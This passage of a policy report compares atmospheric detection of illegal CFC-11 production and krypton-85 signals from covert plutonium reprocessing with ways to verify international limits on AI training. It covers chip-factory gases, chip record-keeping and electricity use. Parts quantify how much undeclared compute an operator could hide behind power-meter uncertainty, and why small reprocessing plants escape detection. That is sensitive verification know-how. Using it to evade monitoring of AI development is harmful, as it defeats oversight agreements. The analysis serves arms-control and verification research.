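The Scientific Assessment Panel, the treaty's advisory body of atmospheric scientists, calculated a gap of 10.5–12.5 Gg in 2022 and 11.4–12.8 Gg in 2023. Stations downwind of industrial regions have located part of it. According to EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), a summary by the European fluorocarbon industry's technical body, emissions from eastern China alone in 2023 exceeded what China had reported for the whole country by 4.7 ± 0.7 Gg. That excess accounts for 40 ± 10% of the global gap.

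North-western Europe also emitted more than its governments had reported. Measurements implied emissions of 0.15 ± 0.04 Gg in 2023, about 0.13 Gg more than the countries had reported under the UN climate convention for 2022. This excess is at most 1.5% of the global gap, but it shows that reports can be several times too low even in a region with strict regulation and good monitoring.

About 60% of the missing emissions have no known location. They could come from parts of China that the stations cannot observe, from other countries, or from both.

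### What have the treaty's members done about HFC-23?

The members have mostly asked for more information. TEAP has reported on HFC-23 every year since 2023, each time in response to a new decision. IISD describes the 2024 negotiations over the gas as among the most heated at that year's meeting. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/2*, adopted in 2025, the members asked both expert panels to analyse the gap again. They also invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to examine their own emissions and, if they had not already done so, to explain their calculation methods by February 2026. Only China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information.

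The members discussed the subject again in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they adopted a decision that encourages countries to share emission estimates based on atmospheric measurements, again voluntarily, and asks the scientific panel for more analysis. The reported outcome includes no new requirement for countries to explain differences between their own figures and the measurements.

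HFC-23 emissions fell from a peak of 17,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019 to 14,000 ± 1,000 in 2022, then stayed level through 2024. Stricter controls may have helped, but emissions have remained many times higher than governments report, even though the treaty's members have discussed the gap year after year.

There are several likely reasons exposure worked better for CFC-11. Nobody was allowed to make CFC-11 for foam, so a government that found a plant supplying foam makers could close it. HCFC-22 plants are lawful, and those that supply feedstock have no phase-out date. To control HFC-23, a government has to make sure each plant captures and destroys its waste gas every day, including when the equipment breaks down. The plant gains little from doing so, because hardly anyone wants to buy HFC-23. The words "to the extent practicable" also leave room to argue about how much a plant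 may release.

A government can also deny responsibility for a gap more easily when scientists have located less than half of it. With CFC-11, the stations were downwind of the region that caused most of the rise, and campaigners found companies there using the gas. For HFC-23, a comparable investigation would have to show that particular plants were venting gas that their records listed as destroyed.

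### Feedstock losses: harmful but lawful

Air measurements have also revealed emissions that the treaty does not forbid. The treaty exempts feedstock from its limits, but Reimann and colleagues report a typical loss of 3.6%, about seven times what experts had assumed when they judged the exemption harmless.

Carbon tetrachloride provided much of the evidence. Its emissions should have dropped to a low level after countries ended its other uses in 2010, but they stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Researchers added up the expected feedstock losses at 0.5%, accidental production by makers of PVC plastic, and leaks from landfills and other old sites, but the total was too small to explain the emissions. They eventually raised the estimated loss to 4.3% of production, of which 2% escapes when plants make the chemical and 2.3% when other plants use it.

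Countries reported making roughly 353,000 tonnes in 2024, so a loss of 0.5% would release about 1,800 tonnes and a loss of 4.3% about 15,000.

For most other feedstocks, scientists estimated losses of 2–4% by dividing measured emissions by the production that countries reported. Any unreported production would make this loss rate look higher than it is. But a separate bottom-up calculation gave a similar rate of 3.6%, made up of 2.5% lost in production, 0.5% in distribution and 0.6% when a factory converts the feedstock into its final product.

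Reimann and colleagues projected the effects of these losses to 2100. To compare gases, they converted emissions into the quantity of CFC-11 that would do the same damage to ozone. They measured recovery by the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere at middle latitudes, and calculated when it would return to its 1980 level:

| Feedstock losses from 2024 | Emissions in 2050, as CFC-11 | Return to 1980 level |
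|---|---|---|
| Continue at current rates | 63 Gg a year | 2073 |
| Fall to 0.5% | 30 Gg a year | 2066 |
| Stop completely | 15 Gg a year | 2065 |

Current practice delays recovery by about seven years (range 6 to 11) compared with losses of 0.5%. The additional emissions in 2050 would do as much harm as 33 Gg of CFC-11 a year, which is within the range of 17–37 Gg estimated for the illegal excess at its height in 2014–2018. These leaks are lawful and could do that much damage each year for decades.

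The projections depend on how much feedstock manufacturers will use. They need carbon tetrachloride to make a new generation of refrigerants that warm the climate less, and its use as a feedstock has been growing by 4–5% a year. HCFC-142b is used to make a plastic for electric-car batteries. Reimann and colleagues assumed that most of this growth would slow after 2034 and that production would be flat after 2050. Those assumptions are guesses about markets. But even without further growth, losing 4.3% of the carbon tetrachloride used today would be far worse than losing 0.5%.

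Much of the loss seems avoidable, because the original estimate of 0.5% described well-designed and well-managed plants that existed in the 1990s. Since 1990 the treaty's members have urged one another to minimise feedstock emissions, but a plant that loses 3.6% breaks no limit in the Protocol. Reducing these losses would therefore require either national rules or a new agreement among the members.

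### Is monitoring improving?

Much of the world still has no station that could locate a source as Gosan and Hateruma did. According to UNEP, by the 2025 meeting of the treaty's members, experts were assessing possible sites for regional stations and refining cost estimates.

In Kigali a year later, the members still could not agree to go ahead. The Ozone Secretariat lists the issues as governance, financing, data sharing and liability, especially for new stations in the Global South. The talks failed partly over arrangements for host countries, which would have to accept equipment that might produce evidence against their own industry or a neighbour's. They therefore have reason to care who controls the data and who is liable for mistakes. The members also decided in Kigali to encourage countries to share measured HFC-23 emissions, but this will bring little new information from regions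 where nobody measures them.

The members did approve money for other work, including $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. Of this, $360 million is new and the rest is unspent money from earlier years. The fund helps developing countries meet their obligations and supports the phase-out of HCFCs and the reduction of HFCs. A separate trust fund for research and observations covers work on gaps in monitoring.

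The members also failed to agree on proposals to improve licensing, reporting and action against illegal trade, and will discuss them again in 2027. They decided that TEAP's foam committee, which covers the field where the evidence of a market for CFC-11 came from, normally needs to report only every two years, although they can still request a special report.

Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing ground stations that track the ozone layer. These stations measure ozone and are separate from the networks that sample CFCs. Losing them would make it harder to confirm that the ozone layer is recovering, but would not directly weaken the search for illegal emissions.

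China remains the most important place to watch. Ma and colleagues found a sustained decline in its CFC-12 emissions, which they regard as evidence of a successful phase-out. They also note that the atmospheric observations needed to check this had been notably lacking since 2020. Because CFC-11 and CFC-12 often form together, the decline is an encouraging sign for CFC-11 too, though not proof.

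## What made CFC-11 a good signal, and does chip manufacture have one?

CFC-11 has an unusual combination of properties that let scientists expose the violation without entering a factory or asking the producers' government for access. Chip factories also release long-lived gases, and some of the same stations measure them, but the amounts depend heavily on how each factory runs its equipment, so they do not show how many AI chips the industry makes.

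### Which properties mattered?

Each step from air samples to a finding of illegal production relied on a different property of CFC-11:

| Property | Inference that relied on it |
|---|---|
| The product itself escapes | Emissions that old foam could not explain meant that someone had made new CFC-11 |
| It lasts about 52 years | A small change in concentration was enough to calculate the world's yearly emissions |
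| It mixes worldwide | Flasks from 12 remote sites could represent the whole atmosphere |
| It has no natural source | People were responsible for the whole increase |
| Legal emissions should have been falling | Even a slower decline in concentration was a warning |
| Anyone downwind can sample it | South Korean and Japanese stations could locate emissions in China |

CFC-11 lasts so long and mixes so well that its concentration in the air is an integrating observable, a measurable quantity that adds up an activity wherever it takes place. Producers could not have hidden their emissions by moving to another province or dividing the work among many small plants. Scientists could detect the emissions without knowing where to look or even suspecting a violation. They needed downwind stations only to locate the source.

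CFC-11 has no natural sources, which simplified the calculation. *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (Arnold, Manning and colleagues, 2018) contrasts synthetic gases such as CFCs with carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, which nature also emits. A rise in methane, for example, could come from wetlands rather than human activity.

The expected decline in legal emissions mattered just as much. If countries had still been allowed to make CFC-11 and demand had been growing, an extra 13 Gg a year could have looked like ordinary growth.

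The link between how much CFC-11 was produced and how much escaped was the weakest part of the case, because nobody knew exactly how much of the new CFC-11 stayed in the foam.

### Krypton-85 and secret plutonium

Intelligence agencies used a similar method decades earlier to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel in a reactor. To extract it, a reprocessing plant chops up the spent fuel and dissolves it in acid, which also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas trapped in the fuel. At La Hague, France's reprocessing site, most of the gas comes out during these two steps, according to the *Annual report 2024* of ASN, the French nuclear regulator.

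Krypton-85 shares most of CFC-11's useful properties. It is a noble gas, so it does not react with other chemicals, and rain does not wash it out of the air. Its only significant source is nuclear fission by humans. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) cites estimates that a reprocessing plant in routine operation releases all the krypton-85 in its fuel but only 8% of the iodine-129 and less than a millionth of 1% of the caesium-137. Equipment can capture 99% of the krypton, but it is costly and no plant is thought to use it routinely.

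With a half-life of 10.8 years, about 6% of the krypton-85 in the atmosphere decays each year, compared with the 2% of CFC-11 that sunlight destroys. Krypton-85 therefore also builds up. In the 1980s, independent American scientists used the total to estimate Soviet production:

Soviet releases ≈ all krypton-85 released, after correcting for decay − American releases

Scientists could use Soviet krypton-85 releases to work out how much plutonium the country had separated. They calculated those releases by subtracting the American share, which they knew, from the world total. This worked because the two superpowers had released most of the world's krypton-85.

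Measuring krypton-85 in the atmosphere would not reveal a small secret reprocessing plant today, because civilian plants release far more of the gas. Schoeppner reports that plants were reprocessing about 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At roughly 1% plutonium, that is 20 tonnes, or 2,500 times the 8 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers enough for a first bomb. A secret plant separating 8 kg a year from similar fuel would add about 0.04% to global emissions. By comparison, the unexplained rise in CFC-11 emissions was about a fifth of the total.

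Inspectors would instead have to find the plant's plume before it dispersed into the background. This is hardest for an undeclared site, meaning a facility that an agreement requires a country to report and that the country has not reported. Schoeppner calculated the average area over which a plume would stand out, assuming that the plant releases gas every day:

| Plutonium separated | Time to separate 8 kg | Detectable area, 2018 background | Detectable area 30 years after declared releases stop |
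|---|---|---|---|
| 22 g a day | 1 year | 850 km² | 18,000 km² |
| 270 g a day | 1 month | 23,000 km² | 275,000 km² |
| 1,100 g a day | 1 week | 120,000 km² | 1,200,000 km² |

If inspectors take air samples at random places, the chance that at least one of them falls inside the plume is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − plume area ÷ search area)<sup>number of samples</sup>

Suppose a search covers 10 million km², roughly the area of China, for a plant that separates 8 kg a month. Each sample has a 0.23% chance of falling in the plume, so a 90% chance of success requires about 1,000 samples. To find the plant before it has separated 8 kg, the search has to collect them within a month, or about 33 a day. Schoeppner's estimate, for regions where the background varies moderately, is about 50 a day. A plant that takes a year to separate 8 kg would require about 150 a day because its plume is smaller.

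Schoeppner and Glaser (2016), in *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing*, were more pessimistic about searching the whole world. They concluded that inspectors could expect to find only plants separating at least 8 kg a week at a feasible cost.

A network of fixed stations would also have difficulty detecting krypton-85 from a small plant. The treaty banning nuclear tests relies partly on detecting radioactive xenon, which decays within days or weeks and so never builds up a large background. About 40 xenon stations can cover the world. Krypton-85 lasts much longer and does build up, so a small plant's emissions become indistinguishable from the background within a few hundred kilometres, and Europe alone might need hundreds of stations. A long lifetime helps scientists measure total emissions but makes a small new source harder to detect.

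The krypton-85 background has started to fall. Britain closed its two reprocessing plants at Sellafield in 2018 and 2022, and *Environmental Performance Review 2025/26* (2026) reports significantly lower krypton-85 releases from the site since the second closure. Brander, Ross and colleagues, in *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited*, found that the background over Germany has declined slightly since 2017. They have weekly samples going back decades and detailed release data from La Hague for some years, yet they still list identifying a new plant as an open question. If all declared plants stopped releasing krypton-85, the number of samples needed would fall by about 20% at once, 60% after ten years and 90% after thirty.

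Krypton-85 is more useful for checking that a known plant has shut down. Two or three stations downwind are enough, because any fresh plume from the site would be suspicious. Their readings could not show whether a working plant was separating more plutonium than its owner declared, because the winds and the timing of releases are too uncertain. As with CFC-11, the evidence is clearest when the permitted amount is zero.

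### Chip factories are easy to find

Making chips is the step in AI development that most resembles making a chemical. In both cases, a limited number of factories make a product that customers use in many other places, so an AI agreement could control chip production.

Chip factories are hard to hide. Advanced ones are huge, cost billions of dollars and depend on specialised equipment. Most manufacturers make the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024) took the locations of chip factories from a list on Wikipedia.

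Memory chip production is also concentrated in a few companies. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside or on top of the processor. *Direct Emissions in Semiconductor Manufacturing Are Increasing Again* (2026), a brief from the European technology-policy think tank Interface, reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supplied practically all HBM in 2024. They also had about 95% of the market for DRAM, the broader type of memory that includes HBM.

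Schoeppner describes a design for a nuclear reprocessing plant that could fit inside an ordinary industrial building and use tanks from the wine or dairy industry. Workers could build it in four to six months, and satellite images would show nothing unusual, but it would still release krypton-85. A chip factory is much easier to see, but it releases no chemical that would identify it as reliably.

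A factory's location and size do not show what it produces. Memory makers can shift capacity between HBM and the memory in ordinary computers, and Micron says that each bit of HBM takes the place of three bits of conventional memory. An agreement that limited AI chips but allowed others would therefore need a way to measure what each factory makes.

### Can the gases from chip factories serve as a count?

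Manufacturers build a chip in layers, depositing thin films and then etching patterns into them with fluorinated gases such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF<sub>4</sub>). The process also leaves deposits on the chamber walls, which manufacturers clean with nitrogen trifluoride (NF<sub>3</sub>). An electrical discharge breaks the NF<sub>3</sub> apart, and the freed fluorine removes the deposits. Some of the gas passes through without reacting and can escape.

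NF<sub>3</sub> and CF<sub>4</sub> have some of the properties of a good signal. NF<sub>3</sub> lasts about 500 years in the atmosphere and CF<sub>4</sub> about 50,000, so both mix worldwide and accumulate. NF<sub>3</sub> comes almost entirely from industry, and CF<sub>4</sub> has only a very small natural source. AGAGE, one of the two networks that measured CFC-11, measures both gases at some of its stations, though this is difficult because they are scarce and volatile. In 2018 only about 20 instruments of the type needed were operating worldwide.

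Arnold and colleagues used measurements from Gosan, the South Korean station that had also recorded the CFC-11 plumes. They had CF<sub>4</sub> data from 2008 but NF<sub>3</sub> data only from November 2013. Because industry records for these gases were poor, they gave their initial guesses an uncertainty 100 times the guessed value. The measurements therefore determined most of the result.

Gosan was close enough to South Korea's factories to give a fairly precise national figure for NF<sub>3</sub>, but not to China's. *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* later used eight AGAGE stations and data up to 2021. Its figures for China include Taiwan:

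| NF<sub>3</sub> emissions (Gg a year) | Gosan only, 2015 | Eight stations, 2015 | Eight stations, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 0.65 ± 0.10 |
| China | 0.36 ± 1.36 | 0.93 ± 0.15 | 1.53 ± 0.20 |
| World | – | 1.93 ± 0.58 | 3.38 ± 0.61 |

*Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021* (Weng, An and colleagues, 2024) used nine stations inside China and estimated the country's 2021 emissions at 1.41 Gg (1.28–1.55), close to the eight-station result. The two estimates for South Korea in 2015 agree less well. They differ by 0.22 Gg, about twice the combined standard error, even though Gosan observes South Korea best.

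One comparison suggests a link between NF<sub>3</sub> emissions and chip production. Arnold and colleagues calculated that South Korea emitted about 20% of the world's NF<sub>3</sub> in 2014 and 28% in 2015, while it had about 20% of the world's capacity for processing silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers make chips. But their estimate of South Korean emissions rose by half between those years, from 0.40 to 0.60 Gg, and chip capacity is unlikely to have grown that fast. Taiwan's chip industry was about as large as South Korea's, but its NF<sub>3</sub> emissions appeared to be lower. That difference is uncertain because Gosan detects Taiwanese emissions poorly.

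#### Other industries release the same gases

Makers of solar cells and flat-panel displays also use NF<sub>3</sub>, and the eight-station study predicts that displays in particular will raise emissions further. Weng and colleagues found high emissions around the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas and in Hubei, which have established chip industries, but also in the northern provinces of Hebei, Henan and Shandong. Plants that make NF<sub>3</sub> can release it too. One of the South Korean hotspots that Arnold and colleagues found was near Ulsan, where a plant produces the gas.

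The main complication for CF<sub>4</sub> is that aluminium smelters also release it, by accident, when the supply of raw material to a cell runs low. An and colleagues estimated that China's CF<sub>4</sub> emissions rose from 4.7 Gg in 2012 to 8.3 Gg in 2021. Nearly half of the increase came from the north-west, which has few chip factories but produces the most aluminium.

A second gas, hexafluoroethane (C<sub>2</sub>F<sub>6</sub>), can help separate these sources, much as carbon tetrachloride helped distinguish new CFC-11 from old. Aluminium smelters usually emit less than 0.1 tonnes of C<sub>2</sub>F<sub>6</sub> for each tonne of CF<sub>4</sub>, while chip and display factories emit more than 0.4. In eastern China the average ratio was 0.28, so An and colleagues concluded that the two sources contributed comparable amounts there.

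The ratio cannot give a precise split between smelters and electronics factories. If smelters emit at exactly 0.1 and electronics factories at 0.4, electronics accounts for 60% of eastern China's CF<sub>4</sub>. If the electronics ratio is 0.8, which is within the published range, electronics accounts for only 26%. Neither figure separates chips from displays or AI chips from other chips.

#### Factories can destroy the gas before it escapes

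Even in a region with no other sources, emissions would depend on how well each factory cleans its exhaust:

emissions = gas used × share left unreacted × share that the cleaning equipment misses

Suppose a factory uses 100 tonnes of gas a year, 20% passes through unreacted, and its equipment destroys 90% of that. The factory emits 2 tonnes a year. If the owner upgrades the equipment to destroy 98%, emissions fall to 0.4 tonnes. The factory could then make five times as many chips without emitting more than before.

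According to Arnold and colleagues, emissions also depend on what a factory makes and on its production recipes, which companies keep secret. They cite an earlier finding that the best estimate of global NF<sub>3</sub> emissions based on industry data was about 35% of the amount derived from air measurements. If analysts cannot predict emissions from what they know about factories, they cannot reliably infer production from emissions.

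Companies' own reports show that emissions are only loosely connected to chip production. Interface added up the direct greenhouse gas emissions of 29 chipmakers. Process chemicals, mainly fluorinated gases, account for 80–90% of these emissions. The total fell by 30% between 2021 and 2023, from 27.3 million to 19.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, then rose by 7% in 2024. Interface says short-term reductions usually come from better exhaust treatment. Demand for memory chips also swings widely, so the total alone cannot show how much of the change came from production.

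Interface suggests that AI helped cause the increase in 2024, because stacking memory chips for HBM requires more etching and cleaning. SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, had the largest increase. But Samsung's emissions rose partly because it included NF<sub>3</sub> for the first time, and HBM was only about 5% of the DRAM market that year. Interface concludes that conventional memory was the main source of demand.

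That small share would also make secret production hard to notice. Doubling the world's HBM output in 2024 would have required perhaps 5–15% more work from DRAM factories, depending on how much extra capacity HBM takes. DRAM is only one of the products whose manufacture releases NF<sub>3</sub>, and the error in the 2021 estimate of global NF<sub>3</sub> emissions was 18%.

Legal emissions of NF<sub>3</sub> are also rising. Global emissions grew by about 10% a year between 2015 and 2021, so an analyst could not treat an increase as a warning, the way they could with CFC-11.

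Fluorinated gases might still help confirm that a factory had closed, if there were a monitoring station nearby and no other source upwind. Measurements from Gosan could locate South Korean emissions to within areas of roughly 3,000 km² at best, which is too coarse to single out one factory in an industrial region with many.

### Finding missing chips through records

Once chips leave the factory, nobody can sample them as a whole. A flask of air from Hawaii contains CFC-11 from every producing country, but an inspector who counts the chips in one data centre learns nothing about how many are elsewhere. The worldwide total has to come from records:

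missing chips = chips made − chips installed − chips in stock − chips scrapped

Suppose manufacturers report making 1,000,000 AI chips. Inspectors find 930,000 in data centres and 40,000 in warehouses, and confirm that owners have scrapped 10,000. The other 20,000 are missing. That gap would be serious, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

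Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. Inspectors can measure the plutonium passing through a large reprocessing plant only to within about 1%. At a plant that handles 10 tonnes a year, that uncertainty amounts to about 100 kg, enough for about 12 bombs. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so an honest count can be exact. The main risks are false entries, copied serial numbers and smuggling.

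However, the subtraction works only if the factory reports its production accurately. If it makes 1,100,000 chips, reports 1,000,000 and sells the rest secretly, the records will still balance. The CFC-11 producers went undetected for the same reason until air measurements provided an independent total.

Inspectors could look for unreported chips by comparing a factory's output with its purchases of blank wafers. But some chips on every wafer are defective, and companies guard their success rates closely. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 large chips. If 70% of them work, the factory gets 42 working chips. If it claims that only 60% work, it reports 36 and can divert the other six, a seventh of its working chips, without buying extra wafers. To catch this, inspectors would need to see test results or count the rejects.

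Memory provides another check. Interface reports that one version of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processor uses 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If memory makers had supplied enough for a million of these processors and the manufacturer reported making only 900,000, someone would have to account for the remaining memory. Hiding the discrepancy would require false records from companies in more than one country. The check would be much weaker in a country that made both the processors and the memory. ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese company, has begun to compete in HBM.

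Chips made before an agreement took effect would pose a separate problem, similar to the bank of CFC-11 in old foam. They would be legal and widely scattered, and there might be no complete list of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating chips at a starting date, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories. Inspectors would then use cameras to check that the chips stayed in place, or the chips could report their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. Cameras and inspections could begin at once, but location reporting would need chips that can resist tampering.

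Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and developers may be able to spread one training run over many sites. A government can refuse to admit inspectors, but it cannot stop its neighbours from sampling the air that blows across the border. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking the declared ones. Chips missing from the records still need electricity and somewhere to run, which may give investigators another way to find them.

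## Can electricity use reveal undeclared AI computing?

Every large AI training run needs a lot of electricity, wherever its chips came from. In 90 days, a data centre that draws 100 MW could do about 500 times as much computing as the strictest proposed international limit allows. But it would add less than 0.01% to China's annual electricity use, and local utilities hold most of the records that could be used to identify it.

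### From power to computation

A chip computes by switching transistors. Every switch takes a little energy, which ends up as heat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power as the sum of two parts:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the electricity the machine uses regardless of what it is computing. Running the chip more slowly lowers its power draw, but the job takes longer, so the operator still has to supply energy for every operation.

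Facility power is all the electricity a data centre draws, including what goes to cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that sites built around NVIDIA's GB200 draw 2.44 times as much power at peak operation as their AI chips alone. The servers use 1.53 times as much power as the AI chips inside them. Network switches and other computing equipment raise that by a factor of 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise it by another factor of 1.4. These figures come largely from design specifications, so real sites will differ.

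An analyst can then convert power into computation:

operations = (facility power ÷ overhead factor ÷ watts per chip) × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

The part in brackets is the number of chips. According to SemiAnalysis, a GB200 draws 1,200 watts per chip, so a 100 MW site could run about 34,000 of them. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves.

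For its newer Rubin chip, NVIDIA gives the number directly: a 100 MW site holds 40,000, or one for every 2,500 watts of facility power. Each can perform up to 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If utilisation is 40%, which is an assumption, then over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) the site performs:

40,000 × 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

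A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, the usual unit for the size of a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Four would prohibit training runs above a stated size, which ranges from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A US executive order of 2023 also required reports, for a time, on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Running the calculation backwards gives the size of site that could reach each limit in 90 days:

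| Limit | Source | Rubin chips | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Strictest proposed ban | 80 | 0.2 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Another proposed ban | 800 | 2 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Former US reporting rule | 8,000 | 20 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Two proposed bans | 80,000 | 200 MW |

The 100 MW site would pass the strictest limit in about four hours. It would need six months to reach the loosest.

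These results depend heavily on the numerical precision the chips use. Rubin is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the 90-day total to about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. At the highest training speed NVIDIA lists, with 4-bit numbers and perfect utilisation, the total would be 1.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, or 22 times the first estimate. Someone trying to rule out a violation has to assume a figure near that maximum. Power data are therefore more useful for ruling out a violation at a small site than for proving one at a large site. With Rubin chips, a site that draws less than about 9 MW could not reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days however its owner ran it, but a site that draws 100 MW might or might not reach it.

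### Could a declared site hide extra work?

A declared data centre could still do undeclared computing alongside its permitted work. Kimpson and colleagues asked how much of this an accurate power meter could rule out. They measured energy use of 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on NVIDIA's older A100 chip. Most of the variation came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also changed the energy per operation by a factor of nearly two.

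Suppose inspectors have confirmed that the declared work ran and that it used 16-bit numbers. Each operation could still have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and inspectors who don't know the true figure have to accept an energy total at the high end. If each operation actually used 1.10 picojoules, the operator could spend the other 1.09 on undeclared work. An 8-bit operation uses as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the operator could hide about two of them for each declared operation.

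The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Given both limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that hidden work could in the worst case equal 116% of the most the chip could do in the declared format. (It can exceed 100% because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.) This worst case assumes every uncertainty favours the operator at once, which may be impossible. The team constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. When they assumed that inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

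An energy total alone is therefore weak evidence about a busy declared site. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about getting a reasonable estimate of FLOP from energy use, but they too expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations.

### How large is the signal?

The unreported production of CFC-11 raised global emissions by about a quarter. A site that draws 100 MW all year uses 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh), a far smaller share of any national total:

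| Background | Electricity used | Share of one 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 10,368 TWh | 0.008% |
| Data centres worldwide, 2025 | 485 TWh | 0.18% |
| US data centres, 2023 | 176 TWh | 0.5% |

The Chinese total comes from S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), and the American total comes from *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026). The worldwide figure comes from the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

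The unreported CFC-11 production raised emissions of the gas by a quarter. Raising the world's data-centre electricity use by the same share would take about 14 GW of hidden computing, or nearly 140 sites of 100 MW each. Raising American data-centre use by a quarter would take 50 such sites.

Small disagreements between official electricity statistics are larger than the amount an undeclared AI data centre would use. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) reports that the country's use grew by 5% that year, while the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports 5.2%. Rounding may explain part of the difference, but 0.2% of China's consumption is about 20 TWh, enough for more than 20 sites of 100 MW. Estimates of total data centre use are even less certain. Tanner and colleagues cite one estimate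 that data centres worldwide could use nearly 1,050 TWh in 2026, more than twice the IEA's figure for 2025.

Unlike legal CFC-11 emissions, data-centre electricity consumption is rising. It grew by 17% in 2025, or about 70 TWh, which is as much as 80 sites of 100 MW would use in a year. In China, electricity use by internet and related services rose by more than 30%. An undeclared site would be a small part of an expected increase.

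### Who has the data?

A national grid's total load combines electricity use from many sites, somewhat as the atmosphere combines CFC-11 emissions from many sources, but outsiders cannot measure that total themselves. China's figure, for example, comes from its National Energy Administration. A government that wanted to hide a data centre could leave the centre's electricity use out of the published figures.

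Finding a particular site takes more detailed records:

| Record | Who holds it | Does an outsider need the host's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from a customer's meter | The utility and the customer | Yes, except through espionage |
| Requests for a grid connection | The utility or grid operator | Yes, unless local rules make them public |
| Regional and national load | The grid operator and the government | Not where they publish it, but they control the figures |
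| Output of on-site generators | The site's owner | Yes, though satellites can see the generators |

Meter readings are the most useful, because they show how much electricity each customer uses and when. Wasil and colleagues say a country can monitor another's energy use without its consent, by obtaining grid data through espionage or placing its own measuring devices. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that energy monitoring requires cooperation from utilities, which seems more realistic for routine monitoring of a whole country. Spies might obtain one region's records, but other countries could not count on getting them every year and might be unwilling to show them as evidence.

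Few places publish much data on electricity use. The IEA says that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. The European Union requires large data centres to report their total energy use, but Tanner and colleagues find that technology companies generally face few such requirements. Grid operators have their own reasons to want better information. The US policy group ARI, which argues for more reporting in *Information is Power* (2026), says that the body overseeing the reliability of North America's grid issued its highest level of alert about data-centre loads in May 2026. Reporting rules meant to keep the grid reliable would also help inspectors, but they would rely on owners identifying their sites correctly.

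Connection requests could give early warning, since a developer has to ask for power before a site can use it. But the IEA notes that data centre developers often ask for larger connections than they need at first, and that some projects never go ahead. A request shows planned rather than actual use, and the applicant supplies the stated purpose.

A site with its own power plant may not need the grid, so missing utility records would not prove that it was inactive. Slow grid connections are already pushing American developers towards on-site gas generation, which the IEA expects to supply about 15–27 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, mostly in the United States. Wasil and colleagues also mention placing a data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption would be harder to separate from the plant's own.

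On-site generation makes a site easier to notice in other ways. The IEA calculates that a site powered by gas needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand to keep its supply reliable, so a 100 MW data centre would need 130–170 MW of generators, plus a steady supply of fuel. The agency already tracks construction of such projects by satellite. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) also estimates facility power from images of cooling equipment, without any electricity records.

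### Which other loads look similar?

If a government does open its utilities' records, an analyst would look for the pattern Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a high, continuous load that changes little between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but telephone exchanges, refrigerated buildings and factories with continuous processes do not. Neither do cryptocurrency mines, which also consist of computers running around the clock. US officials have identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW.

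At this scale, inspectors could probably check every candidate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, although the true number is probably higher. Inspectors could compare each large customer's load with its stated business, for example by checking that a smelter using 100 MW ships metal, and visit any customer whose load did not match.

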